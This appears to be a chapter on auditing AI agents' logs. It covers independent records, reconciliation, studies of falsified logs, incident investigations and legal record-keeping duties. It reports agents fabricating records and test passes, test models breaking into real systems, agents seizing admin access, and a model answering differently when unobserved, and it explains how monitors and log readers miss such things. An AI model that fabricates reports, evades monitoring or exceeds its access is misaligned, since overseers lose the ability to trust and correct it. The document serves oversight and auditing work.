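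The idea of fixing the rule in advance comes from assurance engagements, in which an accountant gives an opinion on somebody else's statement. The international standard for such work requires the accountant to ask, before accepting the job, whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence will be available. Fixing the rule in advance also matters because an operator that chooses its rule after seeing the records can usually find one that it passes.

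The auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant for a payment, the auditor can call the claim contradicted only if the record that should contain the grant is complete.

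### The same log in two worlds

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor can never support such a claim from the audited party's own records alone. The proof compares two possible histories.

An agent could send two emails, both with a valid grant, and log both. Or it could send the same two emails plus a third without a grant, and leave the third out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim that every email had a grant is true only in the first. An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

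Signing the log does not help the auditor tell the two worlds apart, because omitting the email alters neither the signed entries nor any checkpoint of them. The auditor can distinguish them using a mail gateway that records every outgoing message, because it lists two emails in the first world and three in the second. The gateway's record proves only that the agent sent the third email. To show that the email lacked a grant, the auditor also needs a complete log from the authorization server.

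The argument rests on several assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never logs one it did not take. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge the writers' records. An approval made under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. The auditor's method is sound, meaning it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

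The assumption that the agent never logs invented actions is generous, since Replit's agent filled a database with people who did not exist. Dropping it would not make the signed log prove any more, because the auditor would have more possible histories to rule out. It would also weaken a contradiction that rests only on the agent's own log, since the agent might have logged an email it never sent. The assumption about accounts fails wherever colleagues share a password. The mail gateway in the example belongs to another team at the same firm. That is probably independent enough if the auditor suspects the agent, but not if the auditor suspects the firm's management.

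### Coverage, authorization and completeness

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent.

Coverage means having evidence that no violation went unrecorded. An independent record of each action can provide that evidence. Financial auditors do something similar when they get confirmations from outside parties and check that the books include the transactions they confirm. Employees' work often leaves traces elsewhere, but by default there is no independent record to check an agent's log against.

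To prove that an action was authorized, an independent record has to show that a person approved both the action and the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the payee and amount of a payment. If only the harness recorded the approval, the log would look the same even if nobody had approved anything. A server's record that the clerk approved "a payment" would also be insufficient if it didn't identify which one, because the agent could have paid somebody else.

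The third condition is that the auditor tests completeness separately from integrity. Checking signatures and fingerprints tests only integrity, no matter how many outsiders hold checkpoints.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway covers all email only if none can bypass it, and the auditor needs separate evidence of that. Contradicting a claim is much easier, because one well-documented exception is enough.

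### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent reads the documents in one client's folder, summarizes them and sends some by email. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm states that a person approves every external email.

A checkable version of this claim is that the agent complied with the third version of a policy every time it emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026. That version requires a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The records come from the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

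The new claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of such an email without affecting the verdict, so readers should check what a claim like this excludes.

At first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any address, although the task involves a single outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. This may be a reason to narrow the agent's access, but the configuration does not show which emails the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot yet decide whether the claim is true.

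One email in March has a complete record. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11 for one recipient and one attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint match in all three logs, so this email complied. The auditor would need to match every other delivery in the same way to support the claim for the month.

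On March 6, the agent sent a document to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under the user's name, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, the email broke the policy and contradicts the claim for March. The user may well have clicked the button and meant to send the document, but the policy required a grant, and the click did not produce one.

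For another email, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a failing separate from the verdict. That seems important, because otherwise an operator could turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one by losing the log that contradicts it. A customer might go further and require in the contract that gaps in records the operator controls count against the operator.

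The gateway delivered the fourth and last email from the shared account, but the agent's log does not contain it. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but the firm could have rewritten the entire chain because no outside party holds a checkpoint. Even a checkpoint would not have helped if the email never entered the log. The auditor cannot tell who sent the email without another record that identifies the sender. The gateway could have provided that record by logging which program connected to it.

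The March 6 email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month, whatever the auditor finds about the others. Zhao and colleagues have not tested how well auditors would do with this method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some entries, re-signing the shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why a signed log is not enough

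A signed, hash-chained log with outside checkpoints is already far better than what most companies have, so an operator might object that asking for a second record of everything is excessive. Such a log stops the operator from rewriting earlier entries after a dispute begins, when it has most reason to. It also makes it hard for the operator to disown its own entries. If the wholesaler's signed log shows that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, the wholesaler will struggle to deny the change.

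A signed log is better evidence against the operator than for it. When the operator is a wholesaler, a supplier can use one damaging entry to contradict the wholesaler's claim, but the wholesaler cannot support that claim with any number of clean entries, because the entry that matters might never have been written. A signature also doesn't make the entries true. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records, its hash chain verified on all 28. Legal logging duties don't guarantee that the relevant entry exists, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

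A second record of everything would be excessive and would create another store of information about staff and customers. Zhao and colleagues ask only that each kind of consequential action have a named second writer, which records just the fields that the decision rule needs. The wholesaler could manage with the bank statement for payments and the accounting system's history for changes to bank details. It does not need an independent record of every invoice the agent reads.

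A company can keep a long chain and still delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the content, and the content is stored alongside it in encrypted form. After the retention period, the system erases the content and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still verifies. For something as short as an account number, the fingerprint should include random data, because otherwise someone could recover the number by trying every possibility.

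### Beyond any record

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. In each case, even a complete set of records leaves something unproven.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Out of reach even then |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Run records that identify the same model, tool descriptions and controls | Whether the documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
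| Every external action is logged | An independent record that matches the agent's log in both directions | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A valid grant, approved by a person, covering the details of each action | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows our policy | The policy text in force at the time, checked against the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
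| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Valid signatures and chain, an outside checkpoint and an independent record | That nobody could tamper with the log, and events no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excess access | The exact version tested, results for each data source, a comparison with a trivial method, and a rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new company |

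The approver's understanding is probably the most important of these for company records, because so many safeguards end with a person clicking "approve". A grant can show that the clerk's account approved $8,400 for the packaging supplier at 10:02, but not whether the clerk read the account number, knew that it had changed that morning, or felt free to refuse. More logging does not solve this. If a log shows that the payment stayed on the screen for forty seconds, the clerk may have been reading it carefully or talking on the phone about something else.

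A company can at least avoid overstating its evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on Zhao and colleagues' result, requires certain decision records to state what they do not establish. The wholesaler's payment file could note that the clerk's account approved the payment, and that nobody recorded whether the clerk had rung the supplier. An auditor would then know to check the telephone bill, which can show that someone made a call but not what was said.

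## Finding falsified records

The obvious way to find a false record is to read the log for anything odd, which works only if a falsified log looks different from an accurate one. Many companies would have an AI model read the log, since agents write far more than a person can read, but the same limit applies.

Dai and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay*, the study that found no independent record in any of sixteen agent frameworks. They gave five harnesses fourteen programming tasks, eight recreating faults from real production software and six from a public collection of software bugs. Using Claude Sonnet 5, each harness attempted each task twice, for up to seven minutes (140 runs). The researchers repeated the tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro (140 runs) and with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses (84 runs). AI models from three companies and groups of human volunteers then read the records. The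 AI readers also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written.

### What a reader notices

Readers could usually identify the fault the agent had been dealing with. The three models identified it correctly in 91, 81 and 74 percent of the original runs, compared with at most 17 percent when they saw only the final code. A human panel identified it correctly in 11 of 14 runs.

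They were much worse at telling whether a record was false. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined these changes until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time. The results therefore apply to fairly careful falsification, and a clumsy edit would be easier to spot.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
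|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five honest records. Claude was probably the most useful model, though it missed half of the alterations. It detected 66 percent of the fabricated entries but only 39 percent of the omissions and 39 percent of the rewrites.

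Whether a model catches a false statement in a record can depend on the question it is asked. In a separate test, the researchers made a harness add a sentence to 14 records claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and that all of them had passed. Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time they asked what had happened in the run, but flagged it every time they asked whether the record was a faithful account. The direct question did not help with omissions. Claude called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. An operator that uses a model to read logs should ask directly whether anything looks false, but should not expect the answer to reveal what is missing.

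The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported each passage. Claude claimed such support for 87 percent of its quotations, but under the researchers' rule 69 percent had it. For Gemini the figures were 96 and 41 percent. At the wholesaler, a model might report that the bank confirmed a payment when the only evidence is a sentence the accounts agent wrote. The clerk should open the quoted passage and check who wrote it.

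### Comparing the log with a second record

A hash chain still verifies when the harness writes false entries, so it would not have helped these readers. Dai and colleagues kept an independent record of activity a harness cannot avoid, namely exchanging messages with the model, starting programs and changing files. A script compared this record with the harness's own. Anything found only in the independent record was an omission by the harness, while anything found only in the harness's record was a fabrication or a rewrite.

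The 84 runs with GPT-5.5 were the best test of the method because every matching rule had been fixed before they began. The researchers altered 66 of the records, and the comparison caught 64: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with the independent record of a different run, and the script found mismatches in every one.

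The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent, which leaves rejected tool calls out of its records. It left out 37 of the 412 calls (9 percent) that GPT-5.5 sent through it. Nobody had tampered with the software, and the researchers found the problem only because they had a second record. An operator's first comparison may well find ordinary bugs like this one before it finds any falsified records.

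Eliminating false alarms required exemptions to the rules, because harnesses legitimately write things that never pass to or from the model. On an earlier set of runs, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After reading those records, the researchers added exemptions that cut the false alarms to one. Exemptions can also hide real alterations. In a later test, the script flagged a failed result that had been changed to a pass, but an exemption for shortened outputs suppressed the warning.

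These percentages should not be applied to a company's payments, because all the tasks involved programming, none lasted more than seven minutes, and the researchers' own script made most of the alterations. The researchers also gave a model the matching rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It found one weakness, which they repaired, and all 50 of its attempts in the next round failed. The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the independent record and that the company keeping that record is honest. The researchers could check the second assumption for the 84 runs because the model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls. Those copies matched the researchers' copies exactly.

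### Where to find a second record

Bookkeepers have used the same method, called reconciliation, for centuries. They match two records entry by entry, in both directions, to find entries missing from either one. A company can do this without building the researchers' software, because most of the agent's important actions leave a trace in somebody else's records.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it misses |
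|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The account, amount and date of each payment | Whether the invoice was genuine |
| Mail gateway | The time and recipient of each message that went through it | Who sent a message from a shared account |
| Cloud provider's activity log | Who created or deleted storage, servers and permissions | Edits inside a database |
| Backups that the agent cannot reach | What the ledger and supplier file contained on a given night | A change that somebody made and reversed between two backups |
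| Suppliers' monthly statements | The invoices each supplier sent and the payments it received | Payments to anyone who sends no statement |
| Model provider's stored calls | What the harness sent to the model and what the model returned | What happened at the bank |

The operator should draw up this list before anything goes wrong, because some sources, such as detailed cloud logs, may record nothing until the customer turns them on. Whoever does the matching should also collect the records directly, using a credential the agent does not have. For example, a bank statement that the accounts agent downloaded and saved is no longer independent of that agent.

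Backups help find changes that no outsider sees. The clerk can compare Monday night's supplier file with Tuesday night's and check that every difference has a log entry. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, used a similar method to learn what traces an agent leaves. They copied the whole disk of a machine running OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, before and after each action and compared the copies.

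### 1,200 payments in the log, 1,203 at the bank

Suppose the accounts agent's log lists 1,200 payments for March and the bank statement lists 1,203, but the totals agree to the dollar. A clerk in a hurry might look for three missing entries or, seeing that the totals match, decide that three in 1,200 is close enough.

The clerk first allows for timing, since a payment logged late on March 31 may reach the statement in April. Then the clerk matches each entry by account number, amount and the bank's reference. This pairs 1,199 payments. One payment in the log has no counterpart at the bank, and four at the bank have none in the log:

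1,199 + 1 = 1,200 and 1,199 + 4 = 1,203

The difference of three therefore hid five errors. The payment that never happened was for $8,400. The four unlogged payments, for $640, $2,195, $2,450 and $3,115, also totaled $8,400, so the errors cancelled out in the totals.

| Payment | Appears in | What the clerk finds | Type and first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,400 | Log only | The bank never received a request for it | Fabrication. Pay the supplier and stop the agent |
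| $640 | Bank only | The agent paid twice after a slow reply, and the harness logged one payment | Omission. Ask for the second payment back |
| $3,115 | Bank only | The harness crashed after paying and before writing its entry | Omission. Add an entry and mark it as late |
| $2,450 | Bank only | The agent paid through the bank's website, and the harness logged only a page visit | Omission. Remove the agent's access to the website |
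| $2,195 | Bank only | The account belongs to no known supplier | Omission and possible fraud. Call the bank and stop the agent |

The clerk should match each bank payment to only one log entry, and each log entry to only one payment. If both $640 payments were matched to the same entry, the duplicate would not appear in the results. The clerk should also check whether an unmatched payment and an unmatched log entry belong to the same transaction. If the agent pays $8,400 and the log has $84,000, a single rewrite has left both unmatched.

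Some gaps will have innocent explanations, such as a bank combining several small payments into one line. The wholesaler should list these permitted differences before looking at the month's records. Someone other than the person who runs the agent should approve any additions to the list, because a new exemption can hide a real error as well as harmless differences. If nobody can explain a gap, the clerk should leave it open and label it unexplained. The clerk may be tempted to pick the most likely cause, but then nobody will notice if the same gap appears in April.

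A complete match shows that the payments took place, but not that the wholesaler owed the money. If the agent enters a forged invoice and pays it, the log and the bank statement will still match. The clerk can find the forgery only by checking a delivery note or asking the supplier.

### Repeating a claimed test

Some log entries report the result of a check, such as "all tests passed" or "no duplicate suppliers found". Nobody outside the company will have a record of the check, but the operator can often repeat it. For a programming agent, an engineer can run the same tests on the version of the code saved at the time, using a machine the agent cannot reach. For the accounts agent, the operator can look for duplicate suppliers with a simple database query.

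A result that the computer produced at the time is better evidence than a copy of the messages to and from the model. For example, a program returns an exit code when it finishes, a number that normally shows whether it succeeded. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, the harness reported failing tests as passing, both in its record and to the model. A copy of the messages could not expose this because it contained the same falsehood. The exit codes, which the researchers had collected separately, exposed it in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

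An engineer who reruns a test to check an agent's reported result should run it several times before drawing a conclusion. A failure does not prove that the agent invented the result, because some tests pass and fail at random and others depend on an outside service that may have changed. Even if the test passes, the agent may have guessed the result without running it.

Repeating the agent's whole task is a much weaker check. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same inputs can produce different traces, because the model generates its steps anew on each run. A successful second run is therefore poor evidence about the first.

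### How many records to sample

Some records have no second copy and no test to repeat, such as an agent's notes on why it granted each customer a refund. The company then has to read them or ask the people involved, and it will usually do this for a sample. Suppose a share p of the records is false and the reader notices a false one with probability d. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n records is:

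1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are false, a reader who recognizes every false record has to check 299 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A reader who recognizes only 49 percent of them, as Claude did in the *Hearsay* test, has to check 610. At 37 percent, the human panel's rate, the reader would have to check 809. These figures assume a large collection of records with errors scattered at random, and a small collection requires somewhat fewer checks.

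The reader will also raise false alarms. At Claude's rates, someone would have to investigate about 33 of the 610 records to find three falsified ones.

Sampling is a reasonable way to learn whether false records are common, but a poor way to find a single false entry. In the March example, a random sample of 299 of the 1,200 entries has a 25 percent chance of including the fabricated $8,400 payment. If the reader notices only about half of the false entries they read, the chance of finding it falls to about 12 percent. The clerk would have to sample 1,140 entries for a 95 percent chance of including the payment. Even if the same reader checked all 1,200, the chance of finding it would be only 49 percent.

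The harness never logged the other four errors, so no sample of the log could include them. To look for omissions, the clerk has to start from the bank statement and search the log for each payment. A computer can match all 1,203 payments in seconds, so there is no good reason to sample them. Sampling is better kept for the refund notes, and even there the company should read the notes for all large refunds and then choose from the rest at random.

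### The sessions that Anthropic missed

A company can also examine every record on its list and miss an incident because the list is incomplete. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had identified three incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organizations. It reached two of those organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. Records of the break-ins may have existed outside Anthropic, but nobody had compared them with any other records.

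In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had used AI agents to search for relevant sessions because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Because those sessions were not reviewed in July, more careful reading then would not have found the incident. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was about to investigate the earlier incidents.

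Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This design is much better because the first stage covers nearly everything and does not depend on guessing which tests were connected to the internet. However, finding the known incidents again is only a modest check on the search, because the company already knew what they looked like.

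An operator can check its list of runs the way it checks its payments, by comparing it with a separate record. If the authorization server issued credentials for 640 runs in March and the log folder holds logs for 626, the logs for 14 runs are missing, and the operator should find them before it reads any of the others.

### Suspending the agent and keeping the evidence

If the clerk finds a payment to an unknown account, or a logged payment that never happened, the wholesaler should suspend the agent's credentials within minutes, without waiting for the matching to finish. A missing entry for an otherwise correct payment is less urgent, and the agent could perhaps keep working while a person approves each payment.

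The wholesaler should suspend each credential at the service that accepts it, such as the bank or the accounting system. An agent may have more credentials than its operator remembers. In a standard OpenClaw installation, Gruber and Hilgert found separate stores for the model provider's keys, the messaging accounts and the paired devices. They also found files for work handed to subagents and for scheduled tasks, which can restart the agent without a person. Deleting the agent or its folder would stop some of this but would also destroy the best evidence.

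Restarting the machine can also destroy evidence, because OpenClaw keeps its running logs in a temporary folder that many systems empty on restart. It is safer to disconnect the machine from the network and copy the entire disk or, if it is a virtual machine, to pause it and save a snapshot. Somebody should record who made the copy and when, send the copy's fingerprint to the outside accountant, and do all further work on a second copy.

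Gruber and Hilgert rate session transcripts as the richest evidence for OpenClaw, since they contain the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning. Current and older configuration files are also important because they can show what the agent had permission to do at the time. The notes that the agent saves for itself are important too, since they may explain an action several weeks later.

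The wholesaler should also promptly ask the bank, the mail service and the model's provider to keep their records. Dai and colleagues collected the provider's copies of all the calls in their main test within 24 hours. For two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of the calls.

### The agent's own explanation

An investigator who wants to ask the agent what happened should question a copy that has no tools. Asking in the original session would add new text to a session that is itself evidence, and would give the agent another chance to act if any of its tools still work. The investigator should treat the copy's answer as a lead to check against other records.

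In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning when it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model said it believed. It had since rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points within the original session, with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The model also answered follow-up questions inconsistently, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

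Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning also led them to treat the environment as simulated. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the individual tool results without the earlier reasoning. The wholesaler can apply this by giving a reviewer the invoice and the bank entry before the agent's note about them.

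### The gaps in METR's reconstruction

Even investigators with unusually good access may be unable to reconstruct everything that happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face using about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. It includes a long section on what this evidence lacks.

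Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number end early. The agents also exchanged some messages in places that the main collection does not cover. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. METR concluded from this that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. A sample of 100 is enough for a rough estimate like this, but it can easily miss something rarer. If 1 percent of the messages had come from agents with no transcript, there would be a 37 percent chance that the sample contained none of them.

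METR found small false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts and cannot rule out larger alterations that left no sign. It also cannot rule out changes to the messages, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them before OpenAI copied them on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that anyone changed the messages in a way that affected its findings, but a copy made a week earlier would have removed most of the doubt.

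The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice any deliberate deception but says it might have missed it, and it expects that other mistakes remain. It also says it could not have done the work in the available time without the agents. The wholesaler has an easier job, because a script can match all but five of March's payments and the clerk can investigate those five by hand.

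## Legal duties to keep records, report incidents and admit auditors

The wholesaler's clerk could find five payment errors because the bank had kept its own record, whereas METR had to work around missing and shortened transcripts. Legal duties partly determine which records still exist when someone needs to check them. Few of these duties mention AI agents. Most cover a type of record, such as a listed company's accounts or a drug maker's test results, and apply in the same way whether a clerk or an agent made the entry.

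### Logs of high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, a duty that falls mainly on the provider that designs them. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the provider's checks after the sale, or to the operator's monitoring. The article requires specific entries, such as when each use began and ended, only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces.

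Article 19 requires providers to keep the resulting logs, and Article 26 requires the same of operators. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The operators' duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*). datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* therefore describes log-keeping as an obligation that providers and operators share. If an agent runs entirely on the provider's servers, the operator may control no logs and so have none to keep. It could still need them in a dispute, so its contract should give it the right to a copy.

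These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Machinery will follow a separate route, in which the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including Article 19, into the EU's machinery rules, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

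An agent that only enters supplier invoices is probably not high-risk. But Leaseurope notes that systems for judging the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk. If the wholesaler also let its agent decide which self-employed customers get 30 days to pay, the agent might be high-risk too. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties as well. The wholesaler could take on these duties by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, perhaps without anybody noticing.

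None of these three articles specifies who may write the log or alter it afterwards. "Automatic" rules out a log written by hand, but the harness can still be the only software that writes the log, and an administrator can still edit the file. A regulator could argue that a log with missing tool calls fails Article 12 because those events were relevant to a risk, but would first have to know that the calls were missing.

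Six months is also short for company records. If the accounts agent changes a supplier's bank details on January 10, the wholesaler could delete the log in mid-July, and an auditor who examines the year's accounts the following January would find no log of the change. An operator may keep logs longer than the minimum, and the reference to the system's purpose arguably requires this for an agent that works on annual accounts.

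### Accounts of listed companies

American companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must keep books and records that "accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions in reasonable detail. Congress introduced this duty in 1977, along with a duty to maintain internal accounting controls. Those controls must ensure that people access the company's assets only as management has authorized, and that the company compares its recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals. This comparison, a form of reconciliation, already applies to entries that an agent makes.

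SEC Rule 13b2-1 prohibits any person from falsifying these records or causing them to be falsified. In *SEC v. McNulty* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the SEC does not have to prove intent. An AI agent is not a person, so if one makes a false entry, the SEC would have to show that a person or the company caused it. It is unclear whether a manager causes a false entry merely by giving an agent too much access.

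The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires management to report every year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Management may not call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, meaning a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the company would fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time.

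Suppose a listed wholesaler lets its accounts agent enter, approve and record $300 million of payments a year and edit its own log. Management might have to report a material weakness even if the agent has never made a mistake, because the test is what could go wrong. A private wholesaler would not have to report it. For listed companies, this reporting requirement is probably the strongest legal reason to keep those duties separate.

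The rules under the Act require auditors to keep their working papers for seven years, and the company must keep evidence that supports management's assessment. If that evidence includes the agent's log, keeping the log for only six months would be too short. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy or falsify a record to obstruct a federal investigation. This applies to private companies and individuals too. Nobody commits this crime when an agent wipes a log by accident, but a manager might commit it by leaving automatic deletion running to get rid of evidence.

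### Rules against overwriting

Two older American rules go further by dealing directly with changes to records. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep most of the records it covers, including business communications, for three or six years. Until 2023, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. It may now instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original record.

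Either option would prevent an agent at a brokerage from secretly changing an email sent to a customer the day before. But the requirement to identify an individual works poorly for agents, because if an agent uses an employee's login, the trail will show that employee's name.

The SEC has punished firms for missing records without having to show what the records contained. By 2024 it had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms, largely because they had not kept text messages in which their staff discussed business. A brokerage whose agent messages customers through an unrecorded channel could face the same penalties. But the agent's internal tool calls may fall outside the record-keeping rule, which covers only listed types of record and was not written with agents in mind.

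The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires companies to keep, such as a drug maker's test results. Computer-generated audit trails must "independently record" the date and time when the person using the computer creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change may not obscure the earlier information, so an AI agent in a laboratory that replaced a failed result with a pass would have to leave the failed result visible. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself, which for a drug batch is generally until a year after the batch's expiry date.

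Of these rules, Part 11 comes closest to requiring an independent record. If an agent's harness enters a test result and also writes the only trail of that entry, it is hard to call the trail independent. A trail that the laboratory system records and controls itself would fit the rule's wording much better. The rule is somewhat weaker in practice, because the FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement, though other FDA rules on accurate records still apply.

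The audit trail required by Part 11 would still not show a failed test that the laboratory agent ran but never entered. An inspector would need to check the testing instrument's memory to find it.

Customers can impose similar duties by contract. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from American lenders, and its *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement* (2025) requires them to protect their logs from "access, modification, or deletion by unauthorized personnel". The lender decides whom to authorize, so an administrator with permission to edit the log does not break this rule. The document lets each company set its own retention period. It requires a yearly review of access for people and software accounts, which should catch an agent with permissions it no longer needs.

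Fannie Mae's letter *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) adds duties for lenders that use AI in making or servicing these loans. As issued in April, the letter requires lenders to have written policies, with an owner who reviews them at least once a year, and to disclose on request which AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. It contains no separate rule about who may write or alter an AI system's log. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists an update to the letter on October 21. The security requirements now also have a section on AI, which companies must fully implement by January 18, 2027.

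### Draft standards

Technical standards could eventually specify what Article 12 states only in general terms. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and a shared structure for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a company's risk management. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act.

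A final European standard could have more legal effect than an ordinary technical guide. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, the system of a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that its method is good enough. If the logging standard were weak, a provider could therefore keep poor logs and still benefit from the presumption.

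Zhao and colleagues found in September 2026 that the drafts they could read set out what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim. This gap matters more when a company cites the standard to a customer who wants to know whether a person approved every payment than when the standard aims only to help engineers find faults.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) presents priorities for AI safety research that emerged from a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It has no legal force and is not meant as policy. A companion report on agents includes auditability among ten principles, along with least privilege and traceable identity, but acknowledges that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity. The consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented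 many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. Standards alone cannot address this lack of incentive.

### Reporting deadlines

Records are of little use to outsiders who do not know that anything went wrong, so several laws require companies to report incidents, each under different conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers incidents involving personal data. Listed companies use the SEC's Form 8-K to disclose important events publicly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to the developers of the largest models.

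| Rule | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider tells the national authority | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
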